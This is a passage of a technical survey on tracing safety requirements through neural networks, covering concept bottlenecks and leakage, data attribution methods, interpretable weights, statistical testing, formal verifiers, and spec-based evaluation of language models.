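Feifel and colleagues report 15.52% for the simplified baseline in the text of their paper but 14.90% in the table, and they don't explain the difference. The prototype detector does better than either figure. The simplified baseline is the fairer comparison because the full baseline uses two refinements that they left out of their own detectors. Nobody knows whether a prototype detector with those refinements would reach 11%.

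These figures exclude pedestrians less than 50 pixels tall or more than 35% hidden. With the example camera from the discussion of R1's operating conditions, an adult is 50 pixels tall at 34 meters, so a test with this cutoff would not cover the last 16 meters of R1's range.

Feifel and colleagues plotted the cell descriptions from 16 images as evidence that the detector meets the six requirements. Correct detections clustered around the prototypes, and the background lay farther out. Missed pedestrians and false alarms fell in between, though many were also close to a prototype. Feifel and colleagues call this evidence qualitative and leave test cases for the requirements to future work, so the trace matrix has no column for test results.

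### Finding concepts in an existing network

Teams that don't want to rebuild an existing detector around concepts can use concept embedding analysis to look for concepts in the trained network. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, adapted the technique to large object detectors. An engineer picks a layer and attaches a small linear model that weights the layer's outputs at each position and returns a score for a concept such as "eye". A few labeled images are enough to train the small model, and the detector's own weights don't change. The small model's weights form a vector, called the concept's embedding, which can serve as the target of a trace link.

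Schwalbe uses these embeddings to check whether a network represents the concepts its task needs, build a readable approximation of its logic, and check rules. In *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic* (2022), Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid test the rule that heads and limbs belong to a person, at every pixel. If the head score at some pixel is 0.9 but the detector's person score nearby is only 0.2, product logic gives the rule a truth value of 1 − 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, so the monitor raises an alarm of 0.72. Once the concept models exist, the monitor needs no labels, so it can run while the car is driving. Schwalbe and colleagues found that a single rule could reveal a substantial proportion of detection errors. The monitor can't reveal a pedestrian whose body parts left no usable signal in the chosen layer.

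A failed search for a concept in a neural network is hard to interpret because the search itself may be at fault. In *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, Schwalbe and Schels (2020) looked for the digit 3 in a traffic sign classifier with 98.2% accuracy. Their best score for the overlap between the regions they found and the real digits was 0.473, where 1 is perfect. With the same classifier and the same loss, the score was only 0.094 when the small model used for the search had no preparatory round of training.

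Even a successful search shows only that a layer contains information about heads, not that the detector uses it. Koh and colleagues make this objection to all such methods, since an engineer who finds the "head" vector still doesn't know how to change that concept alone and see whether the output changes. Schwalbe and Schels propose splitting the network into modules at layers with known concepts and giving each module its own requirements, but they had not yet tried this on pedestrian detection.

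### Leakage

A concept score is a number between 0 and 1, so it can carry more information than a yes or no. Suppose the team replaces the fixed rule in LLR-1.4 with a trained output layer that receives the raw scores. After joint training, the `head` unit might give 0.97 for a real pedestrian and 0.80 for a face on a billboard. Both scores pass a test with a threshold of 0.5, but the output layer can learn to report a pedestrian only when the score is above 0.9. According to the trace matrix, the car brakes because it has found a head, but the decision depends on a difference between people and posters that is not in any requirement. If an engineer corrects the billboard's score to 1 because it does show a head, the car brakes for the billboard.

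Researchers call this leakage, and it is the main objection to using concepts as a design layer, because the trace links look complete but misdescribe the network's computation.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed that a network's concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts themselves. Their network had to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no" and could support no more than 50% accuracy. The network reached 69%. Training was sequential, so the concept predictor *g* learned without any information about odd and even numbers. Its scores still varied with the shape of each digit, and the label predictor *f* used that variation.

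Missing concepts make this worse. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the right answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the bottleneck had units for only two of them. Given only the true values of those two concepts, a network would rank a random "yes" case above a random "no" case with probability 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999 because its two units also carried information about the third number.

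Medical images show the same pattern. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained X-ray networks with a single concept each. The typical error was 0.44 to 0.50 grades with joint training, but 0.59 to 0.80 for a predictor given the concept's true value. Independent training gave 0.58 to 0.79, about what one concept should allow, and they suggest it may be the only one of the three training methods that works as intended. But when they mapped which pixels affected the "wing pattern" unit of a bird network, the map covered the whole bird under independent training too. They acknowledge that the mapping methods may be at fault, but a unit could be misnamed even when it leaks no extra information.

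#### Why concept tests don't catch it

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, trained two networks, differing only in *λ*, on pictures of simple shapes. Both predicted the concepts and the final answers with an accuracy of 1.000. The researchers then replaced the predicted scores with the true concept values. One network lost no accuracy, and the other's fell to 67 percentage points below the accuracy achievable from the true concepts. Both networks would pass tests of LLR-1.1 to LLR-1.3, so a team also needs to test the output with corrected concepts.

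Good results on that test don't rule leakage out either, so Parisini and colleagues also measure it directly. For one concept, their main score is

leakage = max(0, (*I*(*ĉ*, *y*) − *I*(*c*, *y*)) / *H*(*y*))

Here *c* is the concept's true value, *ĉ* is the network's score for it and *y* is the right answer. *H*(*y*) is the uncertainty about the answer, and *I* is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. A leakage of 0.05 means the score carries an extra 5% of the information needed to determine the answer.

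*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports this score for four designs, with one training run each. The standard bottleneck scored 0.052. Concept embedding models, which give *f* a vector for each concept instead of one number, scored 0.098, and a probabilistic variant scored 0.108. An energy-based design scored 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. A trace through those concepts would therefore be wrong, even though their scores are clean.

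### Remedies, and a case for allowing some leakage

The simplest remedy is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before *f* receives it, as the code for LLR-1.4 does, and to train the two parts independently. Parisini and colleagues treat such networks as free of leakage by construction, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a lot about simple images. The remedy also reduces accuracy. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) points out that under independent training *f* learns from correct concepts but then has to work with *g*'s mistakes.

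Other remedies restrict what can flow through the layer:

- *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) regards rounding as a makeshift version of a more general principle, that a score should keep all the information about its concept and nothing else.
- *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) fixes in advance which concepts may influence which outputs.
- *Concept Flow Models* (2026) arranges the concepts in a tree, so each answer depends only on those along one path. With random, meaningless concepts, a tree with *m* decision points needs about *m* times as many of them as a flat layer to keep the classes apart.

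Fixed paths would make a trace matrix more useful even if they didn't reduce leakage, because a blank cell would then mean that a concept can't affect an output.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and without leakage an incomplete list makes a network inaccurate. With only 22 of the bird concepts, an independently trained bottleneck identified 47.6% of the birds, while a network with the same 22 units plus 500 unnamed ones identified 73.3%. Espinosa Zarlenga added a loss term that trains the network to answer correctly when all the named concepts have their true values. Correcting a concept then improved the output. On average, the network shared 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted units for each species with the independent bottleneck, while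 two training runs of the independent bottleneck shared 4.5.

This is a good answer to the charge that leaky networks ignore their concepts, but a weaker one for traceability. The 500 extra units are orphans by design, and they account for about 26 points of accuracy that can't be traced to any requirement. Because they are separate units, an engineer can switch them off and measure how much the output depends on them, which is much harder when the same information is inside the `head` score. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that a spare unit didn't reliably learn the missing concept, and that the named units still leaked.

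### How much of R1 can become concepts

Some of R1 doesn't need a concept layer. Ordinary code can compute whether a pedestrian is "in the vehicle's path" from the position of the bounding box and the steering angle. "By day and by night" describes the conditions for data and tests. "At 10 to 50 meters" can be checked partly with geometry, but size in the image isn't enough to determine distance, because a child 1 meter tall at 20 meters looks as tall as an adult at 34 meters.

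For the remaining word, "pedestrian", body parts work well only at close range. With the same example camera, a head 23 centimeters tall covers 23 pixels at 10 meters but fewer than 5 at 50 meters. At the far end of R1's range, a detector may be able to use little besides the overall outline, which would make LLR-1.1 almost impossible to meet.

The list of body parts is also incomplete. If someone in a wheelchair with a blanket over their legs is behind a low wall, only their head may be visible. Parisini and colleagues recommend checking for such gaps before building anything, by training several versions of *f* on the true concepts. If even the most flexible version isn't accurate enough, concepts are missing. For R1, the team could apply LLR-1.4 to the human labels and list every pedestrian it fails to report. This completeness check is an advantage of the approach, since DO-178C doesn't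 directly require one, but it covers only the people in the labeled images.

Parisini and colleagues conclude that a task doesn't suit a concept-based network if the check finds gaps and the team can't label more concepts. Stricter concept training does not reliably solve the problem. When they removed concepts from their datasets, leakage rose in 14 of 15 cases. With rounded scores and the fixed rule, the detector misses the person behind the wall, and an engineer can trace the miss to LLR-1.4. With raw scores and a trained output layer, the detector may well find that person, but it would do so using information that the trace matrix attributes to a head, a torso or legs.

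## Tracing back from weights to data and requirements

A reviewer can trace the service-mode line in `brake_request` upward and find that it matches no requirement. Data requirements, loss terms and concept layers work downward from a requirement. An auditor who receives a finished detector needs to work upward, from a surprising output or a group of weights to a reason for it.

Researchers have tried to recover the link from weights back to data and requirements after training, by estimating which training examples caused an output, explaining the weights, and extracting rules from the network. They can also create part of this link during training by limiting which weights each example may change.

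### Influence functions

The obvious way to find out what a training image contributed is to remove it, retrain and compare. For 100,000 images, that means 100,000 training runs. An influence function estimates the result from the finished network alone. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took the idea from statistics. If a team removes training example *z*, the loss on a test example *t* changes by about

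(1/*n*) · ∇*L*(*t*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

- *n* is the number of training examples.
- ∇*L*(*z*) is the gradient of the loss on the training example at the final weights. It is large when the network still gets that example wrong, so outliers and mislabeled images have more influence.
- *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Its inverse measures how weakly the training data holds the weights in place. The weights move furthest in directions that barely affect the loss on other examples.
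- ∇*L*(*t*) converts the movement of the weights into a change in the loss on the test example.

Suppose the toy detector has three training images: a pedestrian by day, (1, 1), with target 1; a signpost at night, (1, 0), with target 0; and an empty road by day, (0, 1), with target 0. The best weights are (1/3, 1/3), and the pedestrian scores 0.67. The formula, applied to the score instead of the loss, predicts that removing the empty road would raise the score to 0.78. Retraining without that image raises it to 1.0. The predicted increase is only a third of the actual increase because the formula assumes a tiny change, and this image is a third of the data.

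The formula also assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. A simple linear classifier of handwritten digits meets these conditions, and Koh and Liang found that the estimates for it closely matched retraining. Deep networks don't meet these conditions. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) used rank correlation to compare the estimates with retraining on several architectures. Rank correlation is 1 if both methods put the training images in the same order and near 0 if the orders are unrelated.

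| Network | Handwritten digits | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, 2,600 weights | 0.87 | not tested |
| LeNet, 44,000 weights | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

These figures are for the test image with the highest loss. For a more typical photograph, ResNet-50 scored only 0.09, and on ImageNet the correlations for two randomly chosen test images were below 0.15.

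This evidence is limited because each figure comes from one test image and 40 training images. The retraining results are also noisy. When Basu and colleagues trained the ImageNet network a little longer without removing any images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68. A change of that size could easily hide the effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million.

#### What the formula really estimates

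In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) traced most of the mismatch to three differences between the formula and ordinary retraining. The toy detector with only two images, the day pedestrian and the night signpost, shows one of them. After long training, its weights reach (0, 1) and both errors are zero, so the formula gives both images an influence of zero. If the team deletes the signpost and continues training from those weights, the weights stay the same, as the formula predicts. But if the team retrains from zero weights without the signpost, the weights end at (0.5, 0.5), and the signpost's score is 0.5 instead of 0.

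The other two differences come from practical shortcuts. Engineers usually add a damping term to invert *H*, which acts as a penalty on moving far from the current weights. They also stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so part of the change from retraining comes from the extra training. The remaining errors, from the linear approximation and from solving the equations inexactly, were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

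So the formula estimates fairly accurately how this network would change if it had to forget one example while keeping its weights and its other predictions close to what they are now. Bae and colleagues call this the proximal Bregman response function, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts the same interpretation. The estimate is good enough for finding mislabeled images, but it doesn't support a claim that the detector would have found a missed child if image 48213 had not been in the dataset, because a new training run could produce a quite different network. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still describes the original formula as performing poorly in practice.

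### Predicting what retraining would do

Newer methods aim to predict directly what a network would output if it were retrained on different data. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) proposed the usual test of these predictions, the linear datamodeling score. To compute it, researchers retrain the network on many random subsets of the training data and take the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs.

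TRAK treats the network as a linear function of its weights near their final values. It compresses each example's gradient into a few thousand numbers by random projection, applies a standard formula for linear classifiers, and averages the results over several trained networks. On CIFAR-10 it scored 0.33 with 5 independently trained networks and 0.36 with 100. Earlier methods of similar accuracy needed over 100 times as much computation.

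A score of 0.36 is low, but it may be enough to find the most important examples. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) shows that the linear approximation adds substantial error but still separates highly influential examples from uninfluential ones, unless the compression is too strong. But the formal results cover only models with fewer weights than training examples, and large networks usually have more weights than examples.

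Park and colleagues tested whether TRAK could find the training sentences behind a language model's factual statements. An ordinary text search was better than TRAK at finding the sentences that the benchmark listed as sources. But when they deleted the sentences TRAK had selected and retrained the model, it lost more accuracy on those facts than when they deleted the listed sources. This suggests that the examples that state a fact are not always the ones that most affect whether the model learns it. Similarly, engineers who link R1 to images based on what the images show could miss the ones that most affected the detector.

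#### MAGIC

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids the approximations by differentiating through the whole training run. In the original two-step run of the toy detector, the day example contributed 0.5 to *w*₁ according to the list of gradient steps, and the final value of *w*₁ was 0.25. Without the day example, the signpost would already have scored 0 and would not have lowered *w*₁, so *w*₁ would have ended at 0. The real effect of the day example is therefore 0.25. Differentiating through both steps gives exactly this value because it includes each example's effect on later steps.

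When the researchers removed a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data, MAGIC's predictions for a small ResNet scored 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier method. For fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the earlier methods did no better than guessing. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) report scores of 0.91 for a 10-million-weight ResNet and 0.995 for fine-tuning a 92-million-weight language model. The ResNet score fell to 0.78 when they removed 5% of the data.

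MAGIC makes predictions for one particular training run, with fixed starting weights and a fixed order of images. The training procedure must also respond smoothly to small changes in the data, which many standard procedures don't. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training for a few hundred steps first and using the resulting weights as the starting point, but then the method can't account for the data used in those steps.

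The main practical limit is computation. Each test case takes as much as three to five training runs, so explaining why SMIRK's detector missed 165 pedestrians within 50 meters would take the equivalent of roughly 500 to 800 runs. Chen and colleagues tried to share the computation among 500 test cases. With 50 passes instead of 500, their method scored 0.34 on the ResNet and 0.39 on the language model, and with 100 passes it scored 0.45 and 0.55.

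A safety team might only need to trace a slice of test cases, such as crouching pedestrians at night, rather than individual cases. Chen and colleagues use the fact that one pass can measure any weighted sum of test cases. The average loss on a slice is such a sum, so one pass would score every training image for that slice. The team could then add up the scores for each tag to estimate how much each data requirement contributed. This would give the trace link a measured strength, although these experiments cover classifiers and language models, not detectors.

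### Explaining the weights

Data attribution bypasses the weights, whereas parameter decomposition tries to split them into parts with separate functions. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the approach on toy models, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced its unreliable gradient-based estimates of which parts matter. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then applied an improved version to a whole four-layer language model with 67 million weights.

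Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of matrices that each respond to one pattern in the input and add one pattern to the output. A second network learns to predict which of these parts matter for a given input. Training favors decompositions in which few parts matter at a time and the others can be removed in any combination, including the most damaging combinations a search program can find.

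The result had about 10,000 active parts, and the model used an average of 205 of them at each position in a text. Many have recognizable roles, such as responding to the word "it" or to the first character of an emoticon. This would fix the problem of a trace matrix with a tick in almost every cell, because about 98% of the cells would be blank for a given input.

The blank cells are only partly reliable. Removing supposedly unimportant parts at random left the model predicting text only as well as the original had after 27% of its training. Keeping only the parts rated most important lowered that figure to 8%. A short search for harmful removals found some that changed the predictions moderately, and a search 16 times as long found some that made them useless. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness may be too strict, because the search can exploit random noise in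 unused parts. Still, an auditor couldn't assume that a group of parts has no effect on R1 because its cells for R1 are blank.

#### Networks with mostly zero weights

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes models trained to have weights that are easier to explain. The training program sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every step. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The models learned to predict Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark.

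For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit, or set of units and connections, that still performs the task when every other unit is frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and 9 connections. An early layer computes two signals, one for the presence of a quotation mark and one for its type. A later layer uses the presence signal to find the opening mark and copies its type to the output. Removing a circuit's units severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient.

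The four main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task uses only 9 of them. An upward trace would also have to explain the other 32. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) addresses this problem and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models.

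For a model of a given total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues haven't managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also call the models extremely inefficient to train and run, and doubt that they will ever match leading language models. These limits matter less for pedestrian detection, where networks can be much smaller. SMIRK's detector has only 7.5 million weights in total. It is still unknown how many pedestrians a detector with mostly zero weights would miss.

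### Rules extracted from a finished network

*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposes a way to write something like low-level requirements after training. In a ReLU network, each unit is either on or off for a given input. The method looks for a pattern of on and off units that always gives the output a particular property, then removes units from the pattern until every remaining one is necessary. The result is a contract that if an input produces this pattern, the output has this property.

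For example, the small brake network from the discussion of monotonic networks computes 0.5 · max(*v*, 0) + min(*v* − 40, 0) + 40, where *v* is the closing speed. When the middle term is zero, *v* is at least 40, so the output is at least 60. This gives the contract "if the closing speed is 40 kilometers per hour or more, brake demand is at least 60%". A reviewer can check whether that is desirable. Since R2 contains no such number, the rule should go to the safety assessors like any other derived requirement.

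The contract describes what the network does, which may not be what it should do. If a team adopted every extracted rule as a requirement, the network would comply by definition and the trace would be worthless. The trace becomes useful when the team compares the extracted rules with requirements that people wrote independently.

For a camera network, the comparison is much harder. A pattern of units corresponds to a region in a space of 6.2 million pixel values, and one output may need many such regions. A reviewer could look at the images that fall in a region but couldn't interpret its boundary. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* also acknowledges that formally proving a contract may be infeasible for large networks.

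### Limiting what each example can change

*Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a way to decide during training where a network learns something. The engineer assigns each kind of data to a region of the network. When the training program computes the gradients for an example, it multiplies them by a mask, usually 1 for the assigned region and 0 elsewhere. For a single weight, the update becomes

*w* ← *w* − *η* · *m* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

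where *m* is the mask value for that example. The mask changes only the updates, so all regions still contribute to the output.

In the toy detector, a team could send day images to *w*₂ and night images to *w*₁. Training on the day pedestrian and the night signpost then raises *w*₂ to 1 and leaves *w*₁ at 0. The trace matrix now has blank cells where ordinary training had filled them in, and each weight links to one kind of data. Although the trace is perfect, the weights (0, 1) give the same daylight detector as before.

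The separation is also less complete than the mask suggests. An example's error depends on the output of the whole network, so if training had already set *w*₁ to score upright shapes highly, the day pedestrian would have changed *w*₂ less. A team would therefore need to test the separation, for instance by setting one region's weights to zero and measuring which slices get worse. If night performance drops sharply and day performance doesn't change, that is some evidence of a link between the region and the night data.

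### Does finding the right place help?

In `brake_request`, the line that explains a behavior is also the line to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that this does not hold for facts in language models. Researchers had located the layers where a fact seemed to be stored, and many supported their findings by editing those layers and showing that the model's answer changed. But editing other layers often worked better, and where a fact seemed to be stored did not predict the best layer to edit. A successful edit alone doesn't show that the edited layer was necessary or the best choice.

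Later work answers part of this objection. Gao and colleagues tested whether their circuits were necessary by removing them. Bushnaq and colleagues got their model to complete emoticons with a surprised face by editing a single part of it, with limited side effects. However, conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects, and they say they chose this case because it looked easy.

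An auditor can also reply that explaining a behavior is a separate task from changing it, and that a trace link could still help explain it. But then the link would help an engineer who has to repair the network much less.

### What an auditor could find

The network that reported a traffic cone as a helicopter is a good test of these methods because no requirement specified that behavior. Data attribution can begin only after someone notices the false report. It would probably identify pictures of helicopters with triangular rotor parts, all of which are legitimately linked to a requirement. The engineer would learn why the network made the mistake but would find no orphan in the trace. Gradient routing has the same weakness, since the part of the network that learned from helicopter images would contain both the correct behavior and the mistake.

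Extracted contracts are derived from the network, so they could expose the problem earlier. However, a reviewer would still need to see a picture of a cone to recognize that a region labeled "helicopter" includes cones.

Reading the weights is the approach most likely to reveal unrequested behavior before anyone observes it. Gao and colleagues give one clear example. Their model decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted from this circuit that a long list would dilute the average and cause the model to close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The model did fail in this way, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

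That model writes Python, and Bushnaq and colleagues list vision networks as future work for parameter decomposition. Reading circuits is also slow. Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple.

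## Tracing requirements to tests and proofs on the finished network

A team can also link each requirement directly to evidence about how the finished network behaves, instead of tracing it to the weights. The team then traces R1 to a set of tests or a proof, without the low-level requirements that nobody can write. DO-178C already allows this at level D, and the US aviation regulator leans toward the same approach for neural networks.

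Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, proposed a version of this tracing for automated driving. They point out that structural coverage doesn't suit neural networks. A network with smooth activation functions has no branches, so a single test reaches full coverage. With ReLU units, every unit is a branch, and the number of branch combinations doubles with each added unit. They would therefore replace the coverage target with proofs of safety properties of the trained network. They also wanted to link individual units to recognizable features, but found that existing methods could do this only partially.

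### Testing R1 slice by slice

R1 as written allows no misses, and no number of tests can show that a detector never misses. The team therefore has to choose a permitted miss rate, say 1%, and a level of confidence, say 95%. If the detector's true miss rate is *p*, it gets through *n* independent tests without a miss with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a detector with a miss rate of *p* = 0.01, the probability of passing *n* independent tests without a miss first drops below 5% at *n* = 299. So if a detector passes 299 tests without a miss, the team can claim with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 1%.

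If the 299 images come from the whole range of conditions, the claim holds only on average across that range. To make the claim separately for each of the 5,760 combinations in the earlier breakdown of R1's operating conditions, the team needs 5,760 × 299, or about 1.7 million, tests. That is eight times as many images as SMIRK's developers used for verification, and theirs came from a simulator. The tests also have to be independent, so 299 consecutive video frames wouldn't qualify. At 30 frames a second, they cover about ten seconds and may all show the same pedestrian.

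Allowing no misses also rejects good detectors. One that misses only 0.1% of pedestrians in every slice would still miss about 1,700 in the whole campaign and fail in a quarter of the slices. The team can allow a few misses per slice if it runs more tests:

| Misses allowed | Tests per slice | Tests for 5,760 slices | Chance that a detector with a 0.5% miss rate passes a slice |
|---|---|---|---|
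| 0 | 299 | 1.7 million | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 2.7 million | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 3.6 million | 39% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 6.0 million | 57% |

Every row gives the same 95% confidence, but the later rows are fairer to a detector that really does meet the requirement.

The team has to pick a row before testing. If it plans for 299 tests but would extend the run to 473 after one miss, because that row allows one, a detector that misses 1% of pedestrians has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

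Larger slices require fewer images. Testing every pair of conditions instead of every full combination takes at least 8,970 images, which is 299 times the minimum of 30 for pairwise coverage. But a detector could fail on distant crouching pedestrians in snow and still pass every slice.

### Reusing the test images

When a slice fails, the team will probably collect more training images, retrain and test again. If it tests on the same 299 images every time, the calculation above no longer applies, because it is valid only if nobody chose the network for its results on those images.

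Suppose the team tries 20 versions, each with a true miss rate of 1%, and keeps the first one that passes. If the versions miss unrelated images, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Real versions of a detector tend to miss the same images, which lowers that figure. But engineers who study the failures and add similar images to the training data can make a network pass the test without improving it much on other images.

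The trace link from R1 to the test result looks the same after one attempt as after 20. Aravantinos and Diehl's rule of using the final test set only once solves this, but a team that fails the test needs new images for its next attempt. The link should at least record how many versions the team has tested on each set, so that a reviewer knows how much to trust the result.

### How a verifier bounds the outputs

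A test covers one input, while a verifier tries to prove that the network obeys a property for every input in a region. Suppose a tiny network takes a car's offset *x* from the center of its lane, between −1 and 1 meter, and computes the strength of the steering correction as

max(*x*, 0) + max(−*x*, 0)

The requirement is that this never exceeds 1.5. Interval bound propagation puts each term between 0 and 1, so the sum is between 0 and 2, which doesn't settle the question. A verifier can then do one of two things:

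- It can split the region. For *x* between −1 and 0, the first term is 0 and the second is at most 1, so the sum is at most 1. The same holds for *x* between 0 and 1, which completes the proof.
- It can bound each term with a straight line. Between −1 and 1, max(*x*, 0) is at most (*x* + 1)/2, and max(−*x*, 0) is at most (1 − *x*)/2. The *x* cancels when the verifier adds the two lines, and the sum is at most 1 without any splitting.

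The best tools first bound the ReLU units with lines, then split units into cases only where those bounds are too loose. They limit splitting because splitting every unit in a network with 300 ReLU units could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases.

A thousand random tests of this network would also find no violation, but they couldn't rule out a narrow peak between the tested points. The proof rules out such a peak, and it doesn't depend on how often each input occurs on the road. If the property is false, the verifier may find a counterexample, which the team can keep as a test case. The verifier may also run out of time before reaching a result.

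### The highway motion predictor

Cheng and colleagues applied the idea to a network that suggests maneuvers on a highway. Its 84 inputs describe the car's own speed, the nearest vehicles in each direction and the road. It outputs a probability distribution over sideways speed and forward acceleration. The requirement is that the network never suggests moving left at high speed when there is a vehicle on the left.

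The researchers first checked that the training data contained no examples of moving left with a vehicle on the left. They trained several networks on the same data and translated each one into linear constraints, with a yes-or-no variable for each unit that can be on or off. A solver then searched for the highest average leftward speed each network could suggest when a vehicle was on the left.

| Layers × units | Highest leftward speed (m/s) | Time |
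|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10 | 0.69 | 5 seconds |
| 4 × 20 | 0.47 | 9 minutes |
| 4 × 25 | 2.11 | 28 seconds |
| 4 × 40 | 1.96 | 11 minutes |
| 4 × 50 | 1.73 | 3.7 hours |
| 4 × 60 | not found, but proved to be at most 3 | 3.1 hours |

Some of the networks failed to meet the requirement, although all were trained on the same checked data. A trace from the requirement to that data would have been equally good for every network in the table, yet their worst cases differ by a factor of more than four. This is strong evidence for linking the requirement to the finished network as well as to the data. However, the long verification times were a serious problem, since even the largest of these networks was tiny.

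### What verifiers can handle now

Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, often a minute or two. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

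The networks range from a few hundred weights to 138 million. This selection gives an idea of the properties:

| Property | Weights | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice is safe for a given range of flight states | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| A controller keeps a system within safe states | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 of 12 |
| Estimated life of an aircraft part is stable, monotonic or within a set range | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 of 62 |
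| Image label stays the same when the camera moves slightly | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 99 of 100 |
| Image label survives small pixel changes (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| The same (residual networks) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| The same (vision transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool solved every problem for the largest network but had much more trouble with transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Some of the largest network's problems, however, change only a single pixel.

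Verifiers can also check properties like R2 on networks that don't guarantee them by construction. One new set of 50 problems concerns monotonicity in the collision-avoidance networks, and four tools found counterexamples for all of them.

The closest match to R1 is a set of problems for a simplified object detector. The verifier has to prove that at least one box still reports the same object with enough confidence after any small change to an image. The winner proved this in 66 of 72 cases. But the images are only 52 pixels square, and each proof covers one image and its near copies. A typical camera movement in the table is only a hundredth of a millimeter, which a car at 50 kilometers per hour covers in less than a microsecond. A team could link R1 to thousands of such proofs without showing that the detector finds a pedestrian it has never processed.

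#### Trusting the verifier

A proof is also only as reliable as the tool that produced it. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One unfinished tool gave 955 such answers, partly because of a last-minute bug, while the winner gave one. The runner-up, which two researchers built in two months using an AI coding tool, gave none.

The competition's organizers usually catch a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, compared with 123 for the winner. That may be a real advance, but the designers of this problem set had removed most of the problems that had counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not expose faulty tools. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that a separate program can check.

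Rounding can also undermine these proofs, because a counterexample close to a limit can appear or disappear depending on the software that runs the network. A team can deal with this by proving a slightly stricter property, with a margin like the one Valot and colleagues calculated for the helicopter weight estimator.

### Language models and their written rules

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models describe in ordinary prose how a language model should behave, and both companies use such rules in training. Here too, nobody can link a rule to particular weights, so researchers test the finished models rule by rule.

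In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models against 118 statements from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A language model wrote prompts to test each statement, and the researchers kept 20 per statement, or 2,360 in all. Language models also judged the answers. When each company's own model was the judge, Anthropic's model followed its company's rules 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%.

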